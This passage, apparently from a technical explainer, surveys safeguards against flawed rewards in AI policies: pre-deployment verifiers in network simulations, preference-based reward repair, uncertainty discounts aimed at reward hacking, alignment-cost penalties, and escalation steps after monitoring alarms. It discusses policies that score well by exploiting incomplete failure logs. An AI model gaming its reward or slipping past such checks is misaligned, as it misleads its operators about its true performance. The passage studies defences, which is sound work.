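A policy can respect every limit and still do harm in conditions its designers did not expect. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks*, simulated a check for such harm in a mobile network with two cells, each covering the area around one base station. When one cell became crowded, a model predicted the effect of moving up to half its users to the other cell and proposed a move.

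Just before the move, the researchers cut the neighbour's capacity to 60% and raised its load, the share of its radio capacity in use, by 0.15. The model had never seen such a fault. A separate simulator used current measurements to predict the move's effect, and a verifier compared the prediction with safety limits and blocked the move. The researchers also ran the same policy without the check.

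| Measure | Before the move | After the unchecked move |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the crowded cell | 175.1 | 157.1 |
| Data rate in the crowded cell (megabits per second) | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| Load in the crowded cell | 0.671 | 0.598 |
| Load in the neighbouring cell | 0.413 | 0.586 |

The verifier blocked the move, which prevented a 21% increase in the crowded cell's data rate but avoided extra load and weaker signals in the neighbouring cell. Singh and colleagues report that the neighbouring cell's data rate collapsed after the unchecked move. The comparison covers one simulated run, so it can't show how often the benefits of blocking would outweigh the lost increase.

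It is also unclear which limit the move broke. The verifier's example limit was a load of 0.85, but the neighbour's load averaged 0.586 and was below 0.663 for 95% of the time. The fault alone added 0.15, so if the starting figure of 0.413 dates from before the fault, the move caused only a small part of the rise.

Blocking a good policy forgoes a gain, and approving a bad one causes a loss. If A is running, replacing it with B gains 4 a day and replacing it with C loses 4. Because these amounts are equal, an operator who isn't sure whether a candidate resembles B or C should block it if C is more likely. A verifier could also test a smaller change, such as moving a tenth of the users instead of half, to keep part of any gain.

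The check must draw on information that the policy's designers did not use. If the verifier's simulator counts only logged failures, it will also give C a score of 16. The check must also finish before the command is needed. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a language model's commands in a simplified copy of the network before applying them. Each test took 85 milliseconds, which is fast enough for decisions made every few seconds but not for the fastest radio controls.

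### Repairing the reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use human judgements to correct the reward itself. Their method, preference-based reward repair, adds a learned correction to the hand-written reward for each step a policy takes. The correction starts at zero, and each round works as follows:

1. The method trains a policy on the corrected reward.
2. It records runs of this policy and of a reference policy.
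3. People say which run in each pair they prefer.
4. The method adjusts the correction so that the corrected reward ranks the runs as people did.

If the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, the method tries to leave both runs' rewards unchanged. Otherwise, it prefers to lower the reward of the run that people rejected. In the packing example, the first round compares C, which has a reward of 16, with the reference A, which has 8. People who know about all nine of C's failures prefer A. Lowering C's reward below 8 corrects the ranking and leaves B with the highest reward. Raising A's reward above 16 would also correct the ranking, but the selector would then run A, and the operator would lose 4 a day compared with B.

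In the next round, B runs. People prefer it to A and the reward also ranks it higher, so no further correction is needed. The method only had to learn that C was worse than A, not that C's true value was 4. The method's bias toward lowering rewards fades over the rounds, so it can still raise a reward that was too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. They assume that people compare every pair of runs without error and judge each run by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. They also prove that regret grows at most in proportion to √T, but only for a version with extra exploration and if a run's true value is a weighted sum of known features. The version they tested does not meet these conditions.

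They tested the repair on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. In all four tasks, averaged over three training runs, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a whole reward from preferences and penalising the policy for departing from the reference policy. Policies trained on the repaired reward also beat the reference policy in every task, and the method still did well when the reference policy was random. In the glucose task, however, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, which suggests the repair had not removed every flaw.

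The preferences in these tests were simulated from the true value. In practice, people would have to judge whole runs, and one glucose run has 5,760 steps. They would also need information that the reward lacks. If they compared C and A using the incomplete log, they would prefer C, and the repair would change nothing.

### Discounts and charges

Another approach gives less weight to rewards that look unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures how much several models disagree in their estimates of an action's future reward and how much annotators disagree in scoring the action. The more disagreement there is, the less the reward counts.

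Suppose three models rate one policy at 15, 16 and 17 and another at 10, 16 and 22. Both sets of ratings average 16, but their standard deviations are 1 and 6. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives scores of 15 and 10. This penalty makes the selector less likely to choose a policy because of one estimate that happened to be too high.

In small grid worlds with simulated annotators, Singha reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in the best result. Safety violations stayed near zero when random noise of 10% to 30% distorted the annotations.

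The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with large disagreement. Policy C does not fit this assumption, because models trained on the incomplete log would all learn that C earns 16. Annotators who read the same log would agree with them, so C's reward would get no discount. The method is better suited to errors caused by scarce data. But a good new policy also has little data, so the method may discount its reward too.

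An operator can also charge for outcomes that differ from the ones it wants. Antony Oliver, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, apply this to a system that assigns tasks to agents. The score for giving a task to an agent is

reward − λ × alignment cost

where λ sets the size of the charge. The alignment cost is the distance between the outcomes an agent tends to produce and a reference distribution that describes the outcomes the operator wants. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

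Suppose the operator wants every answer in two seconds. One agent always takes two seconds, and another takes one second half the time and three seconds the other half. Both average two seconds, but the distance is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, since each of its answers is a second off. If both get a reward of 0.8 and λ is 0.1, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. The system would still select the second agent if its reward were more than 0.1 higher than the first's.

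Antony Oliver and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √T, but they measure regret against the combined score, so the guarantee holds even if the reference distribution is wrong. The update rule in their proof also uses every agent's reward in every round, and few services can observe the rewards of agents that didn't get the task.

One suggestion is that the system estimate the reference from recent data when conditions change. This keeps the reference current, but if service has been slowly getting worse, the reference would come to include the poor outcomes it is meant to discourage.

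The table compares what these safeguards require. It includes the penalty for leaving a reference policy.

| Safeguard | What the operator needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or price on failures | An acceptable limit and a reliable count | Audits; lower reward |
| Restricted interface | Which decisions are safe to leave open | Developers' time; lost gains if the interface is too narrow |
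| Check before deployment | How to predict a policy's effects in current conditions | Good policies blocked by mistake |
| Reward repair | Which of two runs is better | Human judgements in every round |
| Uncertainty discount | That errors in the reward cause disagreement | Good new policies held back |
| Alignment cost | The outcomes wanted for each task | Defining and updating the reference |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | The correlation between reward and true value under that policy | Improvements that differ greatly from it |

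### Responding to an alarm

When monitoring raises an alarm, the operator has to decide how much to change. Ghassemi and colleagues propose a sequence of four steps for agents that control a mobile network, each more drastic than the one before:

1. Recalibrate the agent by recomputing the normal values against which it compares its inputs.
2. Retrain part of the agent on recent data.
3. If it has not recovered after a set number of attempts, swap in the most suitable agent from a register of alternatives.
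4. If there is no suitable alternative, fall back to fixed rules.

Recalibration is quick but can hide a real change. Suppose an agent is calibrated to processor use with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If average use rises to 0.60, the agent's input is three standard deviations above normal. Recalibrating makes 0.60 the new normal. This is right if new machines only report use differently, but if they are busier, the agent will stop reacting to the extra load.

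The sequence assumes sound measurements, so an operator should not follow it when an audit has found failures missing from the log. After the new software arrives, B's true value is 6 and A's is 8, so the operator loses 2 compared with using A for each day spent recalibrating or retraining B. B also would not learn about the missing failures from retraining on the incomplete log.

The swap could make things worse, because the proposed system chooses alternatives partly by their recent measured performance. If C were on the register with a reward of 16, it would look like the best replacement. An operator in this position should fall back to A, then repair the log before choosing again.

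Ghassemi and colleagues tested the sequence only in an emulation on a single workstation, with simulated agents. When they introduced an artificial change, the system went through the steps from recalibration to replacing the agent. Retraining took 0.35 hours on a graphics processor. They do not report a test of the fixed rules. They want a person to have the final say over major steps such as replacing an agent, and they say the alarm's threshold and timing still need to be studied in a real deployment.

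### The cost of intervening too often

Responding to an alarm causes a loss even when the alarm is false. Suppose an operator runs a daily test that gives a false alarm on 5% of days, and each alarm means running A instead of B for three days while engineers investigate. Each false alarm then causes a loss of 3 × 4 = 12. Over 300 days, about 15 false alarms would cause a loss of 180. That equals the loss from B's hidden failures over the 90 days it takes to detect them by auditing one day in ten.

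Updating a system on a fixed schedule can also make it less stable. Rahman and Tabassum compared four ways of maintaining a credit-risk model over nine years of loans. They assigned a cost of 5 to each retraining and 1 to each recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers. In the table, ranking is the chance that the model rates a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random one who repaid. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates. Instability is the sum of the average yearly changes in ranking and calibration error.

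| Approach | Ranking | Calibration error | Instability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update only past set thresholds | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the average error but made the model less stable than it was without updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each recalibration adjusted the model too much to peculiarities of the previous year's loans. Another approach updated the model only when changes exceeded set thresholds. It did nothing while borrowers' data changed little, recalibrated after a moderate change if the predicted probabilities were also poor, and retrained after a large change.

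This selective approach was the most stable, but the differences are uncertain because the 95% intervals for all four approaches overlap. The measure also counts improvements as instability, just as it does declines. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only declines, retraining every year was the most stable, at 0.014 compared with 0.017 for the selective approach.
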